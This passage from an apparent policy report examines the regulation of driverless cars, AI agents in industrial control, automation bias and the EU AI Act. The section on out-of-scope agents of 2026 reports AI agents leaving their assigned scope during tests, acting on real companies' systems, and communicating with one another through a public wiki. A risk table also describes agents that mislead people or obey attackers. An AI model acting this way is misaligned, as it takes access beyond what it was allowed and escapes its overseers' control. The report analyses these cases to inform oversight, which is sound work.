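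Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

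Cruise had already received two other penalties. It offered the CPUC $75,000, but a CPUC judge asked why it shouldn't pay more. It eventually paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and required at least two years of closer reporting and quarterly meetings.

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because the company paused driverless service everywhere within days and never restored it in San Francisco. In December 2024, GM stopped funding its robotaxi work, citing the time and resources it would need (GM, 2024). The collision was probably only part of the reason, but being able to withdraw a permit in a day clearly gave the DMV more power over Cruise than any of the fines did.

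### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). As many as 130,000 customers lost power. Driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

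The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, presumably counting each crossing separately. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

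A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and, in a blackout, each car drives for five minutes between requests. Once the staff are fully occupied,

cars standing still = cars in the area − (requests answered per minute × minutes between requests).

With 300 cars, 300 − (40 × 5) = 100 are stationary. With 600 cars, 400 are stationary, so doubling the fleet quadruples the number of stationary cars. If better software lets each car drive for ten minutes between requests, the staff can keep up with 300 cars. The real jam was harder to clear than this model suggests because some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS notes that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

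The city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home, and police directed traffic by hand. Waymo paused its service and returned its cars to their depots in waves. A fault in one infrastructure system had disabled another, the traffic signals, and the cars' response made conditions worse for everyone else on the road, including the emergency services.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its main technical remedy was to give the cars more autonomy, using information about outages to let them cross dark junctions more decisively. This supports the operation-first view on one point, since human approval had itself become a hazard. The outage also showed a problem with treating stopping as a safe state. Stopping may be the safest choice for a car that cannot work out how to proceed, but it can be dangerous when a hundred cars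 do it at once. A regulator could limit the number of cars to what the remote staff can handle in a district-wide power cut.

California's 2026 rules address part of the problem. Local emergency officials can now declare an area closed to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. However, that order won't move a car that is still waiting for an employee's confirmation. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions without suspending it. The closure power comes partly from AB 1777, a 2024 state law, so the rules were not simply a response to the power cut.

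### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The main argument for driverless cars is that they injure fewer people. Kusano and colleagues tested this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They counted crashes over the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025, and compared them with an estimate of how often human drivers crash in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

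The largest gain was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76 to 98%). Crashes of all types with suspected serious or fatal injuries were 85% less frequent. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

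Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The crash data came from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Cruise had filed incomplete reports under the same system. Leaving out a crash would be a more serious breach than leaving out its details, and an injured person would often complain. Still, independent researchers have to trust the company for part of the calculation. The figures for human drivers are uncertain too, because people don't report every minor injury to the police.

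The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison does not show how Waymo's cars would perform against a sober, attentive driver. The comparison covers surface streets in a few mostly warm cities. Crash counts also leave out blocked streets and dangerous manoeuvres that injure nobody. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses.

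Even with these limits, the results are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they operate. They provide very little evidence about deaths, because average human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. This estimate is based on a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers, which safety researchers often use.

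### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is

chance of no deaths = e^(−*rn*).

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which is the basis of the 3 ÷ *n* rule that earlier sections applied to cooling failures and dosing commands. To match the human rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need

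3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing with reasonable certainty that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

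A safe car could also easily fail such a test.

| True death rate of the car | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One tenth of the human rate | 74% |

A regulator who required 275 million miles without a death would reject a car twice as safe as a human driver nearly four times out of five. Only a large service can drive that many miles in a reasonable time, so full statistical proof of a low death rate can't come before deployment, and a rules-first policy that requires it would in effect ban driverless cars.

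California doesn't require enough test driving to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Its two testing stages total 100,000 miles, and completing them without a death would only rule out a death rate more than about 2,750 times the human one. That distance is useful for finding gross faults, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. Injuries provide evidence sooner than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. A regulator would then have to assume that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths, which is plausible but not certain.

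The 3 ÷ *n* rule also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. A major software update or a rare event weakens that assumption. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by December 2025, but it had been through very few power cuts on the scale of San Francisco's. For that danger, the relevant *n* is the number of such power cuts. A regulator could therefore learn more from a simulation of one than from another million ordinary miles.

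### Lives lost by waiting

If driverless cars can't be proven safe beforehand, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), also from RAND, compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It makes this comparison across 500 possible futures, which differ in how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Allowing them earlier saves more lives in nearly all of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over a few decades.

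The calculation assumes that the first cars are 10% safer and that the technology keeps improving. Kalra and Paddock found that confirming so small an advantage in deaths would take billions of miles of driving, so the first assumption is hard to check. A regulator using the 10% threshold might therefore approve a car that is 10% more dangerous.

The result also depends on the public continuing to accept the cars after the first deaths. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, roughly the American figure. Early cars that are 10% safer and do 5% of the driving save 40,000 × 5% × 10% = 200 lives a year, or 1,000 over five years. Mature cars that are 80% safer and do half of the driving save 16,000 a year. If a scandal over the early cars delays the mature ones by more than about three weeks, early introduction costs more lives than it saves. If experience with the early cars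 brings the mature ones forward by a year, it saves another 16,000. (The shares and safety gains here are invented.)

The few lives that early driverless cars save directly matter much less than the cars' effect on later deployment. The evidence on that effect is mixed. Cruise's robotaxi service never recovered from its collision and the concealment that followed, which supports the fear of a backlash. But Waymo kept its permits and expanded in the same city, so the backlash against Cruise did not stop the industry. Honest reporting helps protect public trust, so strict disclosure rules are valuable even to people who want early deployment.

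The earlier objection about shared faults in grid agents also applies to cars, because a faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of them overnight. Two fleets could have the same average death rate even though one carries a small risk of many deaths in a single day. Kalra and Groves counted lives saved over decades, a total that doesn't distinguish between such fleets. A company can reduce the danger by sending each update to 1% of its cars first and watching the results, but this test may miss a fault that appears only in a power cut or a snowstorm.

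Delay is also a harder choice here than it was for data-centre cooling, because it can lead to deaths, whereas delaying the cooling systems mostly lost money. A hospital board could reject a risky saving without harming anyone, but a regulator who keeps a safer car off the road leaves people exposed to worse drivers.

### Driverless metros

Railways removed the driver decades earlier. Driverless lines opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981 and in Lille, France, in 1983. Both ran on tracks that pedestrians and cars could not enter, so the trains never had to recognise a cyclist or interpret a policeman's gesture. Many later lines added platform doors to keep people off the rails.

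Metro engineers could also build on a century of signalling practice. A signalling system divides the track into sections and lets a train enter one only when it is clear. If the train loses contact with the system, it brakes. Stopping is nearly always safe, because the signals hold back the train behind. A stationary metro train is not at risk of being hit by a lorry and doesn't block a fire engine.

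General railway rules and public approval came before driverless operation, but some specialised rules came later. The main international safety standard for automated urban railways, IEC 62267, dates from 2009, 28 years after the line in Kobe opened, so its drafters could use the experience of working lines. The history of metros supports the view that basic protections should come first, but not that the rules must be complete before operation begins.

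A closed track doesn't prevent every fault either. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors.

Cities can't fence off every street, but they could give driverless vehicles their own lanes on some bus or freight routes. That would make the software's task much easier but would leave less road space for everyone else.

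### Vehicle-automation law in the US, the UK and the UN

The United States has no general federal licence for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. Since 2021 it has required reports of crashes involving automated driving. States decide whether the cars may operate, so the requirements differ widely. Texas, for instance, had no state permit for driverless operation until its legislature created one in 2025.

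Britain chose a national law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, the benchmark used in most crash comparisons. The government authorises each type of vehicle, and a licensed operator is responsible for journeys that have no human in charge. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, which addresses the kind of failure seen at Cruise. Ministers aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and in June 2025 they announced that small commercial pilots could start in spring 2026.

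The UN's forum for vehicle regulations writes technical rules that many countries, including Britain and the EU's members, use to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States does not use this system. UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. A person still has to be ready to take over. The forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. (AI that manages road traffic, as opposed to driving a vehicle, comes under the EU AI Act, which a later section covers.)

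## The allied cyber agencies' guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine security agencies published advice on AI in operational technology. The advice gives nobody a power over waterworks or power stations like California's power to take a fleet of driverless cars off the road by withdrawing a permit. The agencies rely heavily on human approval as a safeguard, so much of the advice's value depends on how well people catch an AI system's mistakes.

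### The December 2025 principles

Three of the nine agencies are American: CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The others are the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They give owners and operators of critical infrastructure four principles:

1. *Understand AI.* Staff should know how models fail and practise checking a model's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses.
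2. *Consider whether the plant needs it.* Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job.
3. *Establish governance and assurance.* Owners should assign responsibilities, test the system and audit it regularly.
4. *Build in oversight and failsafes.* Staff should monitor the AI system and be able to bypass or replace it.

NSA (2025) sums up the second principle as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies illustrate it with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. Setting the targets first makes it harder to call a disappointing project a success.

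The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing connection back in. At the waterworks, a program could then forecast demand and recommend a set point but could not reach the pump. This protection works even when no one is paying attention. But an agent that changes set points by itself needs a path into the plant, so an owner who grants that autonomy gives up part of the protection.

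Where AI does act on equipment, the agencies advise owners to limit its active control without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency (delay). They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They don't forbid control without human approval or say how much of it is too much. Latency is an odd reason to involve a person, because an AI system that is too slow for a control loop would be even slower if it had to wait for approval. It is a reason to keep such a system out of fast loops altogether.

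The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make decisions about physical safety in operational technology, because the models can hallucinate. A language model could still summarise overnight alarms for an operator. A model that recommends a chlorine dose is a harder case, because an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation is in practice letting the model decide.

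Testing should start on dedicated test equipment, move to more realistic systems outside production, and only then move to the working plant. An agent for the waterworks might first control a simulated tank, then a spare controller and pump on a workbench, and finally the real pump. Owners should also set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation, for example when the AI system's output falls below a performance or safety standard. The agencies leave the threshold values to each owner.

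The agencies admit that AI standards suited to operational technology are lacking. Current international standards mostly fit office and data systems, and the three the agencies highlight from ETSI, the European standards body, are about cybersecurity. TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, covers physical hazards but sets no requirements. If a government made the four principles binding now, its inspectors would have no detailed standard to check a plant against.

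### How many alarms are real

The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because false alarms distract operators. Even a model that seems accurate can produce many false alarms relative to real faults.

Suppose a model checks 200 pumps once a day, which makes 73,000 checks a year, and the pumps develop 20 real faults. The model detects 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. That gives 18 true alarms and about 730 false ones:

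share of alarms that are real = 18 ÷ (18 + 730) ≈ 2.4%.

An operator who has investigated forty false alarms for each real one has good reason to ignore the next. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about 20% of the alarms would be real. (These figures are invented.)

Alarms also need to show operators where to look. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* observed a control room during simulated storms, cyber attacks and computer failures. Alarms sounded in every scenario, and the paper recommended visual cues that link critical alarms to the relevant application. An AI system that adds its own alarms there may make the operators' work harder, even if each alarm is justified.

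### The May 2026 guidance on agents

Six of the nine agencies, from five countries, published a second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre [ASD's ACSC]), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It covers agents built on language models. The agencies advise organisations to use these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

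The agencies sort the risks into five classes. The waterworks examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class of risk | What can go wrong | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker borrows that access | An agent that reads the maintenance log can also edit set points |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets up permissions or separation badly | A contractor's tool keeps its access after the contract ends |
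| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, misleads people or obeys an attacker | Told to reduce alarms, the agent widens the alarm limits |
| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | A false demand forecast misleads the agents that schedule pumps and order chemicals |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which step caused the harm | Three agents share a task, and their logs don't show which one changed the set point |

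The agencies recommend that operators increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, evaluate it continuously, and reduce its autonomy after failures. When an agent is uncertain, it should by default stop and refer the case to a person. It should have fixed constraints that it cannot override, and it should be unable to alter its own logs. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

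The agencies conclude that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This is close to the rules-first view, since the agencies call governance and human oversight "essential prerequisites". But they don't say what evidence would show that the standards had matured, so an operator who follows the phases can't tell when an agent may move beyond low-risk tasks.

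### From office software to pumps

The May guidance addresses IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governance in operational technology, so applying it to a plant requires some justification.

Much of the guidance applies to both office and industrial agents. Narrow permissions and tamper-proof logs are as useful for an agent that controls chemical dosing as for one that approves invoices. Office agents can also have physical effects. An agent that postpones a pump's maintenance or orders the wrong strength of chemical can cause a failure weeks later without ever connecting to a controller.

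A rule that agents may take only reversible actions is harder to carry over from offices to industrial plants. An office can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but a waterworks can't recall water that people have drunk, so the rule would have to cover a command's effect on the plant as well as the command itself. Stopping to ask a person is also a risky default for some equipment, as it was for the robotaxis in San Francisco and would be for a chlorine pump.

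The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. In a plant, this check would not replace an independent safety function.

### The out-of-scope agents of 2026

During tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went outside their assigned scope and acted on real companies' systems. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had communicated with one another through a public wiki, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*.

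Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the attacks as near misses. By all indications, he writes, nobody had aimed the agents at these companies, and the agents attacked them as a side effect of pursuing another goal. He adds that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover from it. Siemens Energy supplies the energy industry, so it could gain from higher spending on security.

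Others blame the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the attack on Hugging Face negligence.

Both readings can be correct, since carelessness causes many near misses. If lax isolation was the main fault, the remedy is fairly simple, because an inspector doesn't need to understand the model to check whether a test system can reach the internet. But OpenAI had specialist staff and strong reasons to contain its agents, and a town with two water operators would probably do no better.

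The incidents show that an agent told to stay within its scope may still leave it, so a limit on a pump's speed, for example, should be enforced by equipment the agent can't access. They don't show whether an interlock or an operator would have stopped such an agent in a plant. They also don't provide a failure rate, which would require knowing how many comparable runs stayed within scope.

### Bainbridge on the operator who only watches

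*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people make poor supervisors of automatic plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation also removes the practice operators need to do both well.

A skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades without use. After five years of automatic set points, a waterworks operator who was once an expert may take over like a novice, at a time when the plant is already behaving abnormally.

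The operator also needs to know how the plant has been running. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm about a failing pump doesn't have that time.

Operators' attention is also limited. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and FirstEnergy's operators did not notice in 2003. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

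Good automation may hide a growing fault. If a pipe leaks, the controller runs the pump faster and the tank stays at 4.0 metres. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches full speed and the level starts to fall. The fallback thresholds that CISA and its partners recommend should therefore cover how hard the equipment is working as well as the result it produces.

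Bainbridge's most serious objection was that an owner installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

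Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment. Its evidence on manual control compares experienced operators with inexperienced ones, which shows that skill matters but not how quickly experts lose it. Her remedies are still practical. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also observed that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

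Automation does not necessarily make a plant more dangerous overall. It can improve average results while leaving operators less able to step in when it fails. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* notes that autopilots made flying safer, partly by sparing pilots hours of tiring concentration, but also encourage complacency.

### What people do with wrong advice

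*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains that people over-rely on AI either by following a wrong recommendation or by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Most of the experiments with clear numbers come from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

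In a 2026 pilot study, mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations (374 of 748) and about 84% of the correct ones (*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*). They could therefore partly tell the difference.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns prescribers of mistakes. When it worked correctly, it cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. When it was wrong, errors rose by 86.6%. People also missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software at all. If errors are otherwise equally common in both situations, the software reduces the total as long as it is right more often than

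86.6 ÷ (58.8 + 86.6) ≈ 60% of the time.

This supports the operation-first view, because an imperfect adviser can do more good than harm even when people trust it too much. But the calculation weights all errors equally. In a plant, accepting one wrong recommendation about chlorine could outweigh a hundred small improvements in the dose.

Explaining the advice may not help much. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose a manoeuvre with the help of an automated aid. They followed its advice in 75.3% of the trials where it was right and 56.6% of those where it was wrong. People who could see more of the aid's workings followed its wrong advice slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. CISA and its partners recommend explainable AI where possible but call it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for operational technology.

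*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model's confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right, but did not raise it significantly when the model's answer was wrong. People would be in much the same situation if an agent referred only its uncertain cases to them, as the May guidance recommends.

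Operators may also rely too much on an agent's plan when they approve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced software developers tend to treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. At the waterworks, the operator might approve "lower the tank overnight" without knowing which valves the agent will close.

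### Evidence from simulated control rooms

The findings on radiologists and nurses may not apply to plant operators, and the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. Studies in simulated control rooms are closer to real plant work, and some had results more favourable to AI.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) gave 47 people abnormal situations in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. They report that the AI support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the plant's condition. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students, standing in for new nuclear operators, made 25% fewer errors with a support system. Neither result shows how well people catch bad advice, and people who feel less busy aren't necessarily more watchful.

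Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 participants on a formaldehyde plant simulator, in four groups of 23. The first group had basic equipment. The second also had a system that filtered out minor alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added AI support. In the hardest of three scenarios, participants faced a flood of alarms and had to prevent a shutdown for 18 minutes. The researchers searched the plant's ordinary records for signs that predict whether an operator will respond correctly, such as reaction times and silenced alarms, and found some. This suggests that a plant could monitor the operators it relies on as a safeguard, as well as its machines. The participants were mainly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25, so the study provides little evidence about experienced operators whose skills have faded.

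### What an approval step is worth

These results allow a rough estimate of how much protection approval provides. The number of dangerous commands that reach the equipment is

dangerous proposals × (1 − share that the operator catches).

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a year, ten of them dangerous. An operator who does as well as the participants in the study of mostly nurses would let five dangerous changes through and reject about 160 of the 990 good ones. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a device to work at least 90% of the time it is needed, so a person who catches half the errors would not count as a safety function by that standard.

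A more reliable agent changes the result again, because people watch a reliable machine less closely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but fewer than when they worked manually. The catch rates below are invented.

| Agent and operator | Dangerous proposals a year | Share caught | Dangerous commands that get through |
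|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent, attentive operator | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better agent, equally attentive operator | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Better agent, complacent operator | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Better agent, no approval | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The better agent is safer in every row, even with a complacent operator. But the approval step then prevents only one dangerous command in ten years, while the operator still has to approve a thousand changes a year. The owner would protect the town better by having the operator use that time to test the interlock.

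The real catch rate may be much higher than 50%, because a dosing operator can check a recommendation with a jar test, whereas a participant in a medical experiment often has only a written case. A utility can measure this rate by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many its operators reject. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it, so such tests are better run on a simulator.

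### A different form of oversight for each task

Sharma and Pursiainen propose choosing a form of oversight for each task, from unattended operation to a human in command, rather than requiring approval everywhere. The choice depends on the danger of an error, the time available, the complexity of the task and the operator's workload. They accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and regain control in time.

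The level of human oversight differs between sectors. For robots that inspect pipes and dams, the agencies recommend a human on the loop for routine work and a human in the loop when a decision affects safety or the water supply. In hospitals, a human in the loop is the default. Spacecraft can operate unattended or with a human on the loop, because signals take too long to arrive.

This would use an operator's attention better than a blanket rule, because an operator can investigate each change when approving three important ones a week, but not when approving forty an hour.

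Sharma and Pursiainen's proposal is weakest at the change from one form of oversight to another. They want people to take a larger role in a crisis, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that someone who has only been watching is least ready to act at that point. They acknowledge that stress narrows attention and impairs judgement, and call for simulator training and exercises. Somebody also has to recognise that the crisis has begun, which an AI system trained on normal conditions may fail to do.

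Sharma and Pursiainen's argument for the scheme is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment. A suitable test would compare the scheme with requiring approval for every action, using the same operators and the same planted faults. Facilities for such a test already exist. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a replica grid control room with 16 operator consoles at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where researchers tested how grid experts use a machine-learning adviser.

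### Objections to the guidance, and its adoption

BP, five technology suppliers (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the December principles. Contributing doesn't commit them to following the principles.

Operators can object to the workload, because the agencies want them to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, test it away from the plant, audit it regularly and rewrite their emergency plans. Simonovich similarly writes of security upgrades in general that almost nobody has the budget or staff to upgrade everything at once. As with Rana's 111 controls for the grid, the burden would be lighter if owners matched the effort to what each system can do.

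Suppliers could also reasonably object to the agencies' request that they tell customers when they discover that an AI product can give improper advice. Any language model can give improper advice, and the agencies don't define what is serious enough to report, so a supplier would have to send warnings constantly or decide for itself what to leave out. Some other requests are easier to meet, such as letting the operator switch off AI features and saying whether a product works without a constant internet connection.

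Supporters of the operation-first view can also argue that the advice on human approval would have held back Google's cooling system, whose operators found approval too much work. The agencies allow for such cases by advising that unapproved control be limited rather than banned. But a cautious lawyer may take "limit" to mean "avoid", while an ambitious manager takes it as permission.

Adoption is hard to measure because the agencies require no registration, report or certificate. A utility could follow all of the advice without telling anyone, and public praise for the guidance doesn't show that a utility follows it. When CISA announced the May guidance, it asked readers to complete an anonymous survey, but the answers can't confirm what happens in a plant. Purchase contracts would be better evidence. If utilities begin to refuse AI products that lack an off switch or a tested fallback,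 suppliers will have to provide these features, even though the guidance is voluntary.

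## The EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure

A company can ignore the cyber agencies' guidance without penalty, but breaking the European Union's AI Act can bring fines of millions of euros. The Act classes some AI systems as *high-risk*, which means that companies may sell and use them only if they meet a list of requirements. Under point 2 of the Act's Annex III, this class includes AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. Many agents that run a pump or a substation probably fall outside point 2 because of what "safety component" means.

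### The safety-component test

*Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide from Austria's telecoms regulator RTR, gives the Act's original definition of a safety component. It is a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property.

Recital 55, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, describes safety components in critical infrastructure more narrowly. It says they directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud-computing centres. Systems used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

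The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under its recitals, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its supplier intends, and systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation are excluded. According to an independent online guide with the same title, the exclusion does not apply if a system's failure would endanger health and safety. The guide describes the change as narrowing the Act's separate rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, so the change's effect on point 2 is uncertain.

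The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Under the draft, point 2 applies only if the AI system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against physical harm or damage. It can do this by detecting danger or a need for maintenance, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another safety system. The draft excludes systems that only inform, support or optimise. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm anyway.

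Point 2 applies only if a national government has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience. It could therefore classify a dosing agent as high-risk in a capital city but not the same agent in a small town.

The European Commission's companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

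### Cooling, batteries, chlorine and traffic signals

An agent that cuts a building's cooling bill is the easiest of the four to classify, and it is probably not covered. An ordinary office isn't critical infrastructure, and even in a designated data centre the agent's purpose is to save energy. An AI system that controlled the same data centre's fire alarms would be covered.

An agent that times traffic signals is probably covered if the road authority is a designated entity. The Commission lists a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, because a malfunction could cause crashes or block ambulances. A program that analyses traffic flow without changing the lights is outside point 2.

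Whether an agent that dispatches grid batteries is high-risk depends on what it does. Buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive looks like optimisation. Releasing power within a second of a power station's failure looks much more like protection. The Commission gives no example of this, and its nearest high-risk example is AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. Many batteries do both jobs, and a supplier that markets one agent for both would have trouble calling it only a trading tool.

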